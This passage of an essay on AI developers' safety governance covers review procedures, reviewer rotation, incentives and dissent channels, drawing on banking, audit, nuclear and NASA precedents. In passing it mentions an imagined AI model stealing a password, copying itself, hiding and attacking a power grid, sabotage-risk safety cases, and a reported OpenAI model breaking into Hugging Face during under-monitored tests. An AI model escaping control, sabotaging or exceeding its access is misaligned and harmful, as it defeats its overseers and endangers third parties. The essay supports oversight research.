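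Ten such questions for each of five releases would produce 50 scored claims in a year. Staff have to agree beforehand on what counts as a bypass and who decides, and the judge shouldn't be one of the forecasters. Everyone should answer the same questions, or people can improve their scores by choosing easy ones.

### The case for connected prose

Amazon's experience is the best-known argument for continuing to write narratives alongside these numbers and lists. In 2004, Jeff Bezos banned slide presentations from the senior team's meetings. Staff write a memo of up to six pages instead, and everyone reads it in silence at the start of the meeting. Bezos argued that writing a narrative forces the author to work out how ideas relate and which matter most, while slides let people gloss over the connections. In *Working Backwards* (2021), the former Amazon executives Colin Bryar and Bill Carr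 trace the change partly to Edward Tufte, who had already criticized the Columbia engineers' slide.

The evidence that memos improved Amazon's decisions comes mostly from its executives' own statements. The company has succeeded for many reasons, and nobody has compared its memo-based decisions with similar ones that used slides.

A 2002 psychology study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gives this idea some support. They asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and toilets, then had them write out step by step how the devices worked. Afterwards, people rated their own understanding lower. An analyst who has to write "the filters will hold because..." may likewise discover that they can't explain why.

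But explaining can also make people too sure. In a 1991 review, Derek Koehler found that people who explain why something might be true tend to become more confident that it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) showed that adding plausible detail can make a scenario seem more likely, even though no added condition can make it more likely. In their study, professional forecasters rated a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations as more probable than a break in relations.

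Risk narratives often chain several events together. In one, a model steals a password, copies itself, hides and then attacks a power grid. In another, one safeguard after another works as planned. Each added step makes the story more vivid but less likely. If five steps each have an independent 80% chance of going as described, the whole story has only a 33% chance.

Prose seems better at showing whether an argument holds together than at showing how likely its conclusion is. Authors can get the benefits of both prose and likelihood estimates by collecting the estimates first and then writing the narrative to explain them. Barrett and colleagues propose a related test in which decision-makers retell a formal safety case in their own words and defend it without AI help. They haven't yet checked whether this test reveals who understands the case.

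Amazon's practice also reduces the reward for showmanship. People read the memos silently, so a charismatic presenter has no advantage, and by tradition the memos don't carry their authors' names. Neither practice helps if an AI tool wrote the memo, because the person who submitted it may never have noticed the gaps that writing is supposed to expose.

### How structured forms fail

A number can look more exact than the thinking behind it. Murray and colleagues' full cyber scenario has six steps, from the number of attackers to the cost of each attack. If experts were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction at every step, the final figure would be wrong by a factor of 64. Publishing the range along with the best guess helps, and so does rounding. Reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case tried a formal method of weighing its evidence. They found that it made them examine the evidence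 more carefully, but that the resulting numbers weren't directly useful.

Forms also encourage box-ticking, as the Nimrod's safety case showed. An analyst or an AI tool can fill a list of defeaters with weak objections and answer them all. A reviewer can check for this by looking for objections that changed something, such as a probability, a safeguard or a launch date. If none did over several reports, staff are probably choosing objections they already know how to answer.

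The third failure is hedging that protects the author. "We cannot rule out misuse" and a range of 1% to 99% will never be wrong. For this reason, Hemming and colleagues scored how wide people's ranges were as well as how often they contained the truth. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Developers could apply the same rule by requiring a best guess with every range. They would also have to accept that risks correctly rated at 10% will occur about one time in ten. If managers punish the author whenever one does, authors will write that nothing can be ruled out instead of giving a number.

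## Choosing and rotating internal reviewers

The reviewer of a risk report has to notice when its objections are weak or its ranges are too wide to be useful. At an AI developer, the reviewer is often a colleague of the report's writers, owns shares in the same company, and may need the writers' help next month. Reviewer rotation, which means replacing the people who review a team or risk area after a fixed term, is meant to make reviews more independent. Reviewers with fixed terms have less time to become loyal to a team, and their replacements aren't yet used to its assumptions. People who write or approve a safety judgment also know that a newcomer may later find what they left out.

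Nobody appears to have tested rotation in an AI developer. Economists have studied similar rules for bank staff and auditors, with conflicting results.

### Loan officers who expect a successor

*Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) studied a commercial bank whose loan officers reported how likely their own borrowers were to repay. Officers had a reason to hide bad news, because a struggling borrower made them look less capable.

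The bank routinely moved officers to other borrowers, usually after about three years, so the researchers could compare reports written long before a move with those written shortly before one. Officers who expected to move soon reported more bad news, and their reports were more accurate. The bank's lending decisions also became more sensitive to their reports.

Hertzberg and colleagues attribute the change to officers' concern for their careers. Reporting a borrower's problems harmed an officer's prospects less than having a successor expose them. Once a successor was due, hiding bad news would only delay its discovery.

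The bank rotated the people who wrote the reports, whereas reviewer rotation replaces the people who check them. An AI developer could get a similar effect by having each new reviewer recheck a few judgments that the previous reviewer approved. If new reviewers see only new reports, the report writers and the departing reviewer have little reason to fear that their past mistakes will be found.

A new reviewer may also be too eager to find fault. Problems found in a reviewer's first few months look like the predecessor's mistakes, so a newcomer can gain a reputation for rigor by exaggerating them. The developer should check the judgments a new reviewer reopens against later evidence, and count a false alarm against the new reviewer just as it counts a missed danger against the old one.

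Rotation can also make people work less hard. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) examines loans that one officer starts and another finishes. Both officers have a reason to work hard if managers can verify what each one did. But when the information is soft, meaning that nobody else can verify it, managers can't tell whom to blame for a bad loan, so officers may put in less effort.

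Some parts of a safety judgment are harder to check than others. Anyone can later check whether outsiders got past a filter within 30 days, but it is much harder to tell whether a reviewer took proper notice of a tester's feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off. Rotating reviewers should therefore work better where they have written down their probabilities and reasons, because their successors then have something definite to examine.

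### Audit partners before and after a forced change

Auditors are closer to internal reviewers, since they check accounts that someone else has prepared. One partner at the audit firm leads each audit and another reviews it. Since 2002, US law has required firms to replace both at least every five years, as Lennox explains in *Auditor tenure and rotation*.

China also requires partners to rotate. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used Chinese data that researchers can rarely get, on the corrections that auditors made to companies' draft accounts. ACCA (2018), a professional body for accountants, reports how often auditors made such corrections:

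| Stage of the partner's term | Audits with corrections |
|---|---|
| Final year before a mandatory change | 77% |
| First year of the new partner | 75% |
| Years unaffected by a mandatory change | 66% |

Auditors' corrections lowered reported profits nearly twice as often as they raised them. The downward corrections cut profits by 16.2% on average, while the upward ones raised them by about 9.8%.

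The increase in corrections in a partner's final year resembles the loan officers' behavior, because the departing partner expects a successor to look at the same accounts. The increase in the first year fits the idea that a new partner notices errors the previous one missed. More corrections don't always mean a better audit, since a new partner might demand needless changes to look thorough, but that wouldn't explain why departing partners also made more corrections.

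American studies have found no such benefit. *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* compared cases of mandatory rotation, collected from company filings, with several control groups and found no evidence that rotation materially improved audits. The only statistically significant result, which the paper calls somewhat limited, was that companies may be more likely to need to restate their accounts after a rotation, particularly if their audit firm hadn't worked with them for long.

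CPA Practice Advisor (2020), a trade publication, describes this study and another in the United States. Neither found a significant decline in audit quality over a partner's five-year term, the problem rotation is supposed to fix. In Taiwan, Chi, Huang, Liao and Xie (2009) found no consistent evidence that mandatory rotation improved audits.

The results may differ because auditors in China had more loyalty to overcome. Zhang told ACCA that long relationships there may encourage collusion between auditors and clients. American auditors face lawsuits and government inspections, which already give them reasons to be strict. The studies also measured different things. The Chinese data include errors that auditors fixed before publication, while a restatement reveals only errors that everyone missed at first.

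At AI developers, as in the Chinese case, reviewers and authors work closely together and outsiders rarely inspect the result. But a reviewer of biological risk needs specialized knowledge that takes time to learn, so the drawbacks of replacing one could be at least as serious as in the American case. Audit firms that were new to a client had weaker results, which suggests that a new reviewer needs colleagues who already know the work. A developer should avoid simultaneously replacing everyone who remembers the previous model's tests.

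### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Rotation doesn't help much if the people under review can pick a friendly replacement. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different reform in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution.

The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accurate reports.

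Under the old system, auditors systematically reported plants' emissions as just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

These results don't show that rotation works. Duflo and colleagues simultaneously changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Still, the improvement was much clearer than in the studies of audit partners. An AI developer should probably decide who picks its reviewers before spending much time on how long they serve.

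Random checks also require little repeated work. Suppose a second team re-examines a random 20% of a reviewer's approvals and has a 50% chance of finding a serious omission when there is one. If the reviewer has missed serious omissions in ten approvals, the team has a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), though it repeats only about two of those ten reviews.

### Term length and staggered terms

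Short terms waste more of the reviewer's time on learning. Suppose a newcomer works at half strength for the first four months, which costs two months of full work. The share of the term lost depends on its length:

| Term | Share lost to learning | Risk reports in that time, at one every 3 to 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 22% | 1 to 3 |
| 18 months | 11% | 3 to 6 |
| 36 months | 6% | 6 to 12 |

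The last column uses the schedule Anthropic set for its risk reports. A reviewer with a nine-month term might see only one report, which is too few to notice a team repeating a mistake. A 36-month term wastes the least time, but many authors and reviewers may have left before it ends, and a successor's review is little threat to the careers of people who have already gone.

Eighteen months is a reasonable starting term, though no experiment supports choosing it over 12 or 24. The loan officers usually stayed for about three years, and audit partners can stay for five. If learning takes eight months instead of four, an 18-month term loses 22%, and a longer term makes more sense. Cybersecurity reviewers may need shorter terms than biology reviewers because their knowledge goes out of date faster.

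Staggered terms prevent a panel from being weak all at once. A panel might have six reviewers who each serve 18 months and work at half strength for the first four. If they all start together, the whole panel is at half strength for four months, and a dangerous model might come up for review during that time. If the developer replaces one reviewer every three months, the panel never has more than two newcomers and keeps at least 83% of its full strength. Both schedules reduce the panel's average strength by 11%.

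The people whose decisions reviewers check should also not decide whether to renew the reviewers' terms. A reviewer who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. A single fixed term removes that pressure, which a one-year renewable term creates every year.

### Choosing reviewers and planning their next job

A developer can adapt the Gujarat method by keeping a list of qualified reviewers for each risk area and choosing from it by lot. A board committee, or an executive who isn't responsible for launches, should maintain the list. The team under review could object to someone with a conflict of interest but shouldn't be able to name a replacement.

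The reviewer also needs a boss who doesn't lose anything when a launch is delayed. If the head of a product sets the reviewer's pay, the reviewer will know that a harsh report could lower it. Having the board committee set the pay removes that pressure, although committee members may know too little about the reviewer's work to judge it well.

Hiding authors' names can keep reviewers from trusting a report just because of who wrote it. At a computer science conference in 2017, some reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and others couldn't. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin found that those who saw the names were more likely to favor papers by famous authors and from leading universities and companies. NASA managers trusted Calvin Schomburg's opinion on Columbia partly because of his standing.

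In a small company, reviewers can often guess who wrote a report from its subject or style. They also need to question the author. A practical compromise is to give reviewers the report without names and have them write down a first verdict before they meet the authors.

The job a reviewer hopes to get next can influence their judgment. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that credit analysts gave more favorable ratings to companies that later hired them. But the prospect of a new job can also encourage good work. Kempf (2020) found that Moody's analysts who moved to investment banks had generally been more accurate than their peers. Whether reviewers have a reason to be accurate or lenient depends on whether the prospective employer wants accurate people or favors.

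For a year after reviewers' terms end, a developer could bar them from joining any team they reviewed. US law has a similar one-year rule for auditors who take senior financial jobs at a company they audited. But good researchers will refuse to become reviewers if it rules out the most attractive jobs. The developer can reduce this disadvantage by guaranteeing reviewers their old post or an equally good one elsewhere.

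### What AI developers do now

No AI developer is publicly known to require internal reviewers to leave after a fixed term. OpenAI comes closest. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, stated that membership of the company's Safety Advisory Group "will rotate yearly". Leadership could reappoint members for continuity and would consult the board about appointments.

The current version keeps the renewable one-year terms but no longer mentions consulting the board about who joins. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate but doesn't say how often. In May 2026 it was still referring readers to these rules for its release decisions. A member could serve indefinitely under these rules, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published who has served or for how long.

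The risk report and governance sections of Anthropic's policy set no terms for the employees who comment on drafts. The company has a standing group of internal critics, the Alignment Stress-Testing team. Two of its members, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the company's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by one of the report's authors, says the team had the same information as the authors, checked the facts and did its own analysis. The team disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

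Bowman and colleagues wrote that working with Anthropic's Stress-Testing team and with METR led them to substantially revise their account of how sabotage might happen, and supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. They left some disagreements unresolved so they could publish sooner. In 2026, Anthropic again relied on the Stress-Testing team to see the passages it had removed from the public risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Returning to the same team keeps knowledge within one group, but it also gives reviewers and authors time to adopt each other's assumptions.

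Anthropic has stricter rules for outside reviewers. They can't have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. Their organization's success shouldn't depend entirely on business from AI developers, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Employees with shares couldn't meet the financial rule, but Anthropic could also apply the rule on personal relationships and require the Trust's approval for internal reviewers.

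According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. Google doesn't appear to have published how long the forum's members serve or whether they must ever step down.

### How rotation could fail in an AI developer

A company may have too few qualified people to rotate reviewers. It needs enough to equal the number of seats multiplied by (*T* + *C*)/*T*, where *T* is the length of a term and *C* is the wait before someone can serve again. Three seats with 18-month terms and a 36-month wait require nine people. If only five employees understand the subject well enough, the longest possible wait is 12 months. The same few people will then keep reviewing one another, and a reviewer who expects to be the author next year has a good reason to be gentle.

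Secrecy further reduces the number of possible reviewers. Developers restrict access to details of their training methods and to dangerous information about weapons, so a reviewer from another team may not be allowed to see the evidence. Anthropic promises to share its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which partly solves this problem. Some of those employees could serve as reviewers without new access, although checking a report also requires the raw test results.

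A company can also promise more access than it gives. In September 2026, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot program appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors but agreed that they fell short of Altman's pledge. A newly rotated employee could also get less access than promised if the team under review decides which files are relevant.

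Rotation can make career pressure worse, because every reviewer will soon need another job. At an AI developer, the most attractive openings may be on the teams that build the models. A reviewer with six months left might soften a report to keep a future manager happy, even though rotation was supposed to weaken that loyalty. The one-year bar on joining a reviewed team helps, but it won't work if all the good jobs are on two or three teams.

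For a company worried about fluency, the most serious danger of frequent rotation is that it could give the best speakers more influence over safety judgments. New reviewers depend more on a good briefing. In the weight-guessing experiments, confident advisers had the most influence over people who couldn't check their advice, and a reviewer who doesn't know which tests have misled the company before is in a similar position. The previous reviewer may have been too friendly with the team, but would have recognized an old excuse.

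The company can make new reviewers less likely to defer to a draft's authors by controlling what they see first. New reviewers should get the raw results before the team briefs them, and the departing reviewer should give them a written list of unresolved doubts. They could also practice on an old risk report whose main claims have since proved right or wrong. The company can then compare how often new and experienced reviewers send drafts back, and how often those drafts change as a result. If new reviewers accept far more drafts of similar quality, they are probably deferring to the authors.

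### An independent technical authority

Some of these problems come from rotating reviewers, so a developer might do better with permanent reviewers who have real independence. The Columbia board recommended a technical authority that would control NASA's safety requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs, so its engineers could say no without missing a target of their own.

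NASA set up such an authority and later reorganized it. In June 2006, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because they wanted some of the foam on the fuel tank redesigned first. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter in the space station. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

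Unlike the warnings about Columbia, these objections reached the person who made the decision. The safe landing doesn't show that the objectors were wrong, since a flight with even a one-in-ten chance of disaster would usually land safely. An AI developer that copied this arrangement would get reviewers with deep knowledge and secure positions. But permanent staff can come to accept a fault as normal, as NASA's engineers did with damaged O-rings, and the authority alone wouldn't prevent that.

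### Reviewers from other companies

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect each plant roughly every two years. The teams include experienced staff on loan from other operators. They give the plant a confidential grade, which can affect what the operator pays for insurance.

Borrowed reviewers already know how a plant works, so they need less time to learn, and they return to an employer that doesn't depend on the plant they inspected. The operators also have a strong reason to be honest with one another, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Even so, this system can miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. Neither peer reviewers nor federal inspectors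 had caught the damage as it developed over several years.

AI developers compete more directly than power plants in different regions, and a visiting reviewer could learn valuable secrets. But OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated in a limited way in 2025, when they ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Neither company had to open its internal drafts or test records.

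Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for AI safety, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hope to launch it by early 2027. If the body lends out reviewers, they could start with questions that don't require seeing how a model was trained, such as how good a forecast was or how a dissent was handled. The companies would still share an interest in avoiding strict regulation, so their reviewers might be lenient about a fault that all the companies shared.

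### An internal audit function

Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that AI companies should have internal auditors, as is common in other large firms. Internal auditors are employees, but they report directly to the board instead of to senior management. They check whether the company's risk management works, and they can receive reports from whistleblowers.

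A safety reviewer asks whether a model can help a beginner make a weapon, while an internal auditor would check whether the reviewer saw all the results, whether anyone removed a doubt from the summary, and whether the company followed its own rules on who could serve as a reviewer. Auditing requires less knowledge of biology or machine learning, so auditors are easier to find. An audit would also let the board check whether the company was following its rotation rule.

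Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can spot bad practices. A company could also follow every procedure and still reach the wrong conclusion. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of 2026. These auditors would be harder for managers to capture but know less about how the company works day to day.

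### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

The easiest alternative to set up is a devil's advocate, someone in the meeting who is asked to argue against the draft. This requires no new department and can start the same day. In a 1990 review of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that groups tended to make better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they relied on an expert's plan that nobody challenged.

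A person who really disagrees seems to help more than someone assigned to disagree. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups with a genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups in which someone played the part. In a related experiment, Charlan Nemeth and other colleagues found that an assigned devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. People may find it easy to dismiss an objection when they know the speaker was told to make it.

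These experiments used small groups of people who mostly had no stake in the decision, so the difference may be smaller among experts whose company could cause a disaster. A developer can still easily act on the findings, because the private first estimates in the IDEA protocol already show who disagrees, and nobody needs to pretend to disagree. When most of the panel is alarmed, the dissenter will be the person who thinks the model is safe, and the panel needs to hear that argument just as much.

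When all the estimates agree, the panel can look for a real dissenter outside its own members, for example on the stress-testing team or among the testers who used the model. An assigned critic is a reasonable last resort, provided the critic has time to examine the raw results and isn't just improvising objections to a finished report.

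## Changing promotion criteria and protecting dissent

People who sincerely disagree can improve a panel's decisions, but they may keep quiet if speaking up would lose them a promotion. A developer can change what it rewards and make objecting safer. Both are hard because staff adapt to whatever a company measures and may not trust a promise of protection.

### Why prevention earns so little credit

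In their 2001 article *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, who studied improvement programs at large companies, explain that a team can get more done either by working harder or by improving its methods. Working harder raises output immediately, but improving methods takes time away from the work, so output falls before it rises. A team under pressure therefore puts off improvements, its tools and skills decay, and it has to work even harder to keep up. Repenning and Sterman call this a capability trap. Managers often don't see the decay and assume the staff are lazy. When they add pressure, output briefly rises, so they conclude that they were right.

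Suppose, with invented numbers, that two analysts test models at the same speed. One spends all their time testing. The other spends a fifth of it improving the test software, which makes them 5% faster each month. The second analyst completes more work than the first in the sixth month, but the second analyst's six-month total is still 9% lower and doesn't catch up until the tenth month. A company that bases promotions on six months of output would choose the wrong analyst.

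Preventing a problem also removes the evidence that it mattered. If an analyst had noticed in the first week that Anthropic's bioweapon filters weren't running on its contractor platforms, the repair would have been minor and few people would have heard about it. Someone who deals with such a gap a year later briefs executives about it. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) similarly found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

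### What a promotion committee could credit

A committee can correct some of this by asking candidates for evidence that rarely appears in a list of launches and presentations.

| What to credit | What the committee would examine | How staff could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Forecasts that the candidate wrote down before anyone knew the answer | Choosing easy questions |
| Null results | Tests whose plans colleagues approved before seeing any data | Running tests that could never have found anything |
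| Problems found early | Dated reports, with a colleague's estimate of the harm avoided | Filing trivial problems |
| Changes of mind | Dated estimates, with the evidence behind each revision | Starting from an extreme estimate in order to retreat from it |

A study has a null result when it doesn't find the effect it tested for, such as when a model gives beginners no measurable help in a laboratory study. Researchers tend to abandon such results. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed 221 social science experiments from the planning stage and found that almost two thirds of the null results were never written up. Strong results were 60 percentage points more likely to be written up than null results.

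Some scientific journals now accept a study based on its plan, before the researchers collect data. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary psychology papers and 44% of those accepted in advance. The two groups may have tested different kinds of ideas, but the gap is very large. An AI developer could use the same method by giving analysts credit when colleagues approve their test plan, so that the result can't affect the reward.

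A company that rewards analysts only for finding problems gives them a reason to exaggerate danger. Giving careful tests the same credit whether or not they find a flaw also leaves analysts with less reason to slant their results either way.

In Prendergast and Stole's model, changing one's mind looks like a sign of poor ability, but forecasting research gives committees a reason to see it differently. Atanasov and colleagues (2020) found that people who updated their forecasts often and in small steps were more accurate than those who made rare, large changes. An analyst who moved from 10% to 15% and then to 25% as test results arrived has probably followed the evidence more closely than one who defended 10% for three months. But a person can also drift towards whatever the last speaker said, so the committee has to read the reasons for a revision before giving credit for it.

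### When staff work for the score

If a company awards points for these habits, it will favor people who are good at collecting points. Suppose it counts the problems each analyst finds. In a spare week, an analyst could file 40 trivial problems or have an even chance of finding one serious one. The serious problem would have to count for at least 80 trivial ones for the search to earn as many points on average. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that the same difficulty affects any job with several tasks. Strong rewards for the tasks a company can measure draw effort away from those it can't, so a fixed salary may work better than a bonus.

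Safety scores can also leave out the most serious dangers. In 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people. The rig's owner, Transocean, still told shareholders that the year had been its best ever for safety, because the incident statistics in its bonus formula had improved. Its executives received safety bonuses, which they donated to the victims' families after a public outcry.

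Promotion committees can discourage padding by limiting how much evidence each candidate submits. If everyone may present only three findings from the past year, filing 40 trivial ones gains nothing. Someone outside the candidate's team can then check a random sample of the submitted findings against the original records. The committee should discuss the evidence with the candidate rather than add it up, although discussion again gives articulate candidates some advantage. Committee members could reduce that advantage by reading the written evidence and recording a first verdict before the interview.

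### Microsoft's experiment with security and pay

Microsoft is probably the best-known recent case of a technology company changing its rewards to fix a weak culture. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, called the company's security culture inadequate after Chinese hackers read senior officials' e-mail. Microsoft then tied a third of the individual-performance part of its top executives' bonuses to security, starting in July 2024. In August, the company told all employees that security would be a core priority in their reviews and that managers would consider it when recommending raises, bonuses and promotions.

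The early signals about pay were mixed. Chief executive Satya Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures and received $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. But his total pay for the year rose 63% to $79.1 million, mostly in stock, so the cut was small relative to what he earned.

There is little evidence on whether the change worked. Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security, which measures effort rather than results. In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organizations through Microsoft's SharePoint software after the company's first fix for a known flaw proved incomplete. This one failure doesn't show that the new rewards had no effect, since much of the code was old and nobody knows how many attacks the company prevented. The government panel might have checked, but the Trump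 administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A developer that copies Microsoft should decide beforehand what it expects to improve and who outside the company will measure it.

### The US nuclear regulator's procedure for disagreement

Better rewards won't help someone who has an urgent objection today. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an unusually detailed procedure for such cases. While a document is still a draft, an employee can formally refuse to concur with it. Once the agency has taken a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion. NRC (2023) describes how this works:

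1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement with a supervisor or with the managers responsible for the position. Nobody has to keep a record of these talks.
2. The employee then fills in a form that explains the agency's position, what is wrong with it, what could happen if the agency keeps it, and what the alternatives are. They rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low, and can suggest experts to examine it.
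3. A program manager decides within 10 business days whether the case qualifies. The manager may also bring the two sides together to look for a quick settlement.
4. A panel of experts who are independent of the disputed issue investigates and writes a report.
5. A senior manager decides, and gives the employee the reasons in writing. The goal is to finish within 135 business days of the submission.
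6. An employee who still disagrees can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The goal for an answer is 77 business days.

Supervisors must give employees work time to prepare their case and must not count it against them in performance reviews. They are also supposed to consider recognizing people whose objections prove valuable. Someone who fears exposure can ask a manager to submit the case for them, but the program doesn't accept fully anonymous opinions. Until their case is decided, employees must carry out the decisions they dispute.

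The two stages can take 212 business days, or about ten months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so an objection to the first model could easily have still been under review when its successor came out. The NRC's other route, refusing to concur with a draft, would be more useful to an AI developer because it applies before the decision. The developer could keep a slower appeal for disputes about methods that will also affect later models.

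### How NASA sends a disagreement upwards

Under NASA's rules for space projects, team members can agree with a team decision, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. After a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations. They present this together to the next level of management, including the independent technical authority. If that doesn't settle the matter, the dissent goes to higher levels and can reach the head of the agency. The dissenter receives the decision, which also goes into the project's records. In an emergency, people can present the case orally and write it up later.

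This procedure would have suited Rodney Rocha, who didn't want to bypass his superiors over Columbia, because going up a level is now the normal next step. Requiring a joint statement of the facts also reduces the better speaker's advantage, since managers start from a list that both sides accept. That may make the joint statement the part of the process most worth copying at an AI developer.

NASA doesn't appear to publish how often staff file dissents or what happens to their careers, so outsiders can't tell whether people feel safe using the procedure. In at least one recent case, doubts changed a decision. In 2024, thrusters failed and helium leaked on Boeing's Starliner capsule while it carried two astronauts to the space station. Boeing believed the capsule could bring them home safely, but NASA's engineers disagreed among themselves. Unlike with the shuttle Discovery in 2006, the people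 who thought the spacecraft was safe had to prove it, and NASA sent the capsule back empty. It landed without trouble, and the astronauts waited until March 2025 for another ride. As with Discovery, the safe landing doesn't settle who was right.

### What happened to people who objected

The NRC's experience shows that a careful procedure can fail to protect dissenters in practice. *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (Government Executive, 2014) describes the agency's 2013 survey of employees who had filed formal objections. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, and 63% felt that colleagues had excluded them from work activities. A quarter thought they had missed promotions because of their objections, and a quarter reported verbal abuse. Only 32% believed the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The inspector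 general confirmed several of the complaints about performance reviews.

These figures have no comparison group. Some employees who never object also get poor reviews, and most candidates for any promotion don't get it. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer. Even so, it would be hard to explain why three out of four objectors got a poor review if objecting carried no penalty.

Later results look even worse but are weaker evidence. In the 2016 survey, every respondent who had used the differing opinion program felt excluded and overlooked for advancement, Utility Dive reported. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* cautions that there may have been only one such respondent. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who felt this way would run from about 3% to 100%.

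Surveys of the whole staff are more reliable. In 2015, 68% of NRC employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 64% thought people could tell the truth up the chain of command without reprisal. One in five had heard of someone getting a negative reaction for raising a concern within the previous year. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, only 15% of the workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through the differing opinion program. The Union is an advocacy group that often criticizes the agency, and some employees may prefer a quicker route. But a formal channel that most staff would avoid can't be a developer's main protection against a bad safety judgment.

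The agency's own study of reprisal, in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that fear of reprisal may stop people from raising concerns, but that the data didn't conclusively show reprisal to be widespread. The study acknowledged that some employees might wrongly believe, for example, that a manager canceled their training as punishment. It argued that such beliefs still matter because they become office lore and discourage others from raising concerns. The agency made some of the changes in the 2023 rules partly in response to this study.

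Some people think the NRC gives dissent too much room. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes new reactors, argued that the agency must hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources". An AI developer will face the same complaint whenever one person's objection threatens a launch date. The developer can partly address it by setting a short deadline for management's answer and, when the stakes are low, by letting the decision go ahead with the objection attached.

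### Reporting channels at AI developers

The main reporting channels at AI developers are for people who think the company has broken its rules. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024 and runs an anonymous hotline. Under its Preparedness Framework, staff can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Anthropic has promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its scaling policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a route to the board if the complaint is about that officer. Google has a companywide helpline for misconduct. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

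Channels of this kind don't suit an analyst who thinks a risk is 40% when the report puts it at 10%, because nobody has broken a rule that could be investigated. The closest thing to the NRC's process for refusing to concur is Anthropic's practice of sending staff comments to the executives and board members who receive a risk report. But this practice doesn't require anyone to answer a particular objection, as the NRC and NASA must.

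A warning may fail even when it reaches the right person. Months before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cite The New York Times. If it is accurate, the warning was clear and reached people who could act on it, so commercial pressure explains its failure better than a lack of fluency does. A rule requiring executives to answer dissent in writing and send the answer to the board would at least have made it harder to dismiss the warning by citing the release schedule.

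### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

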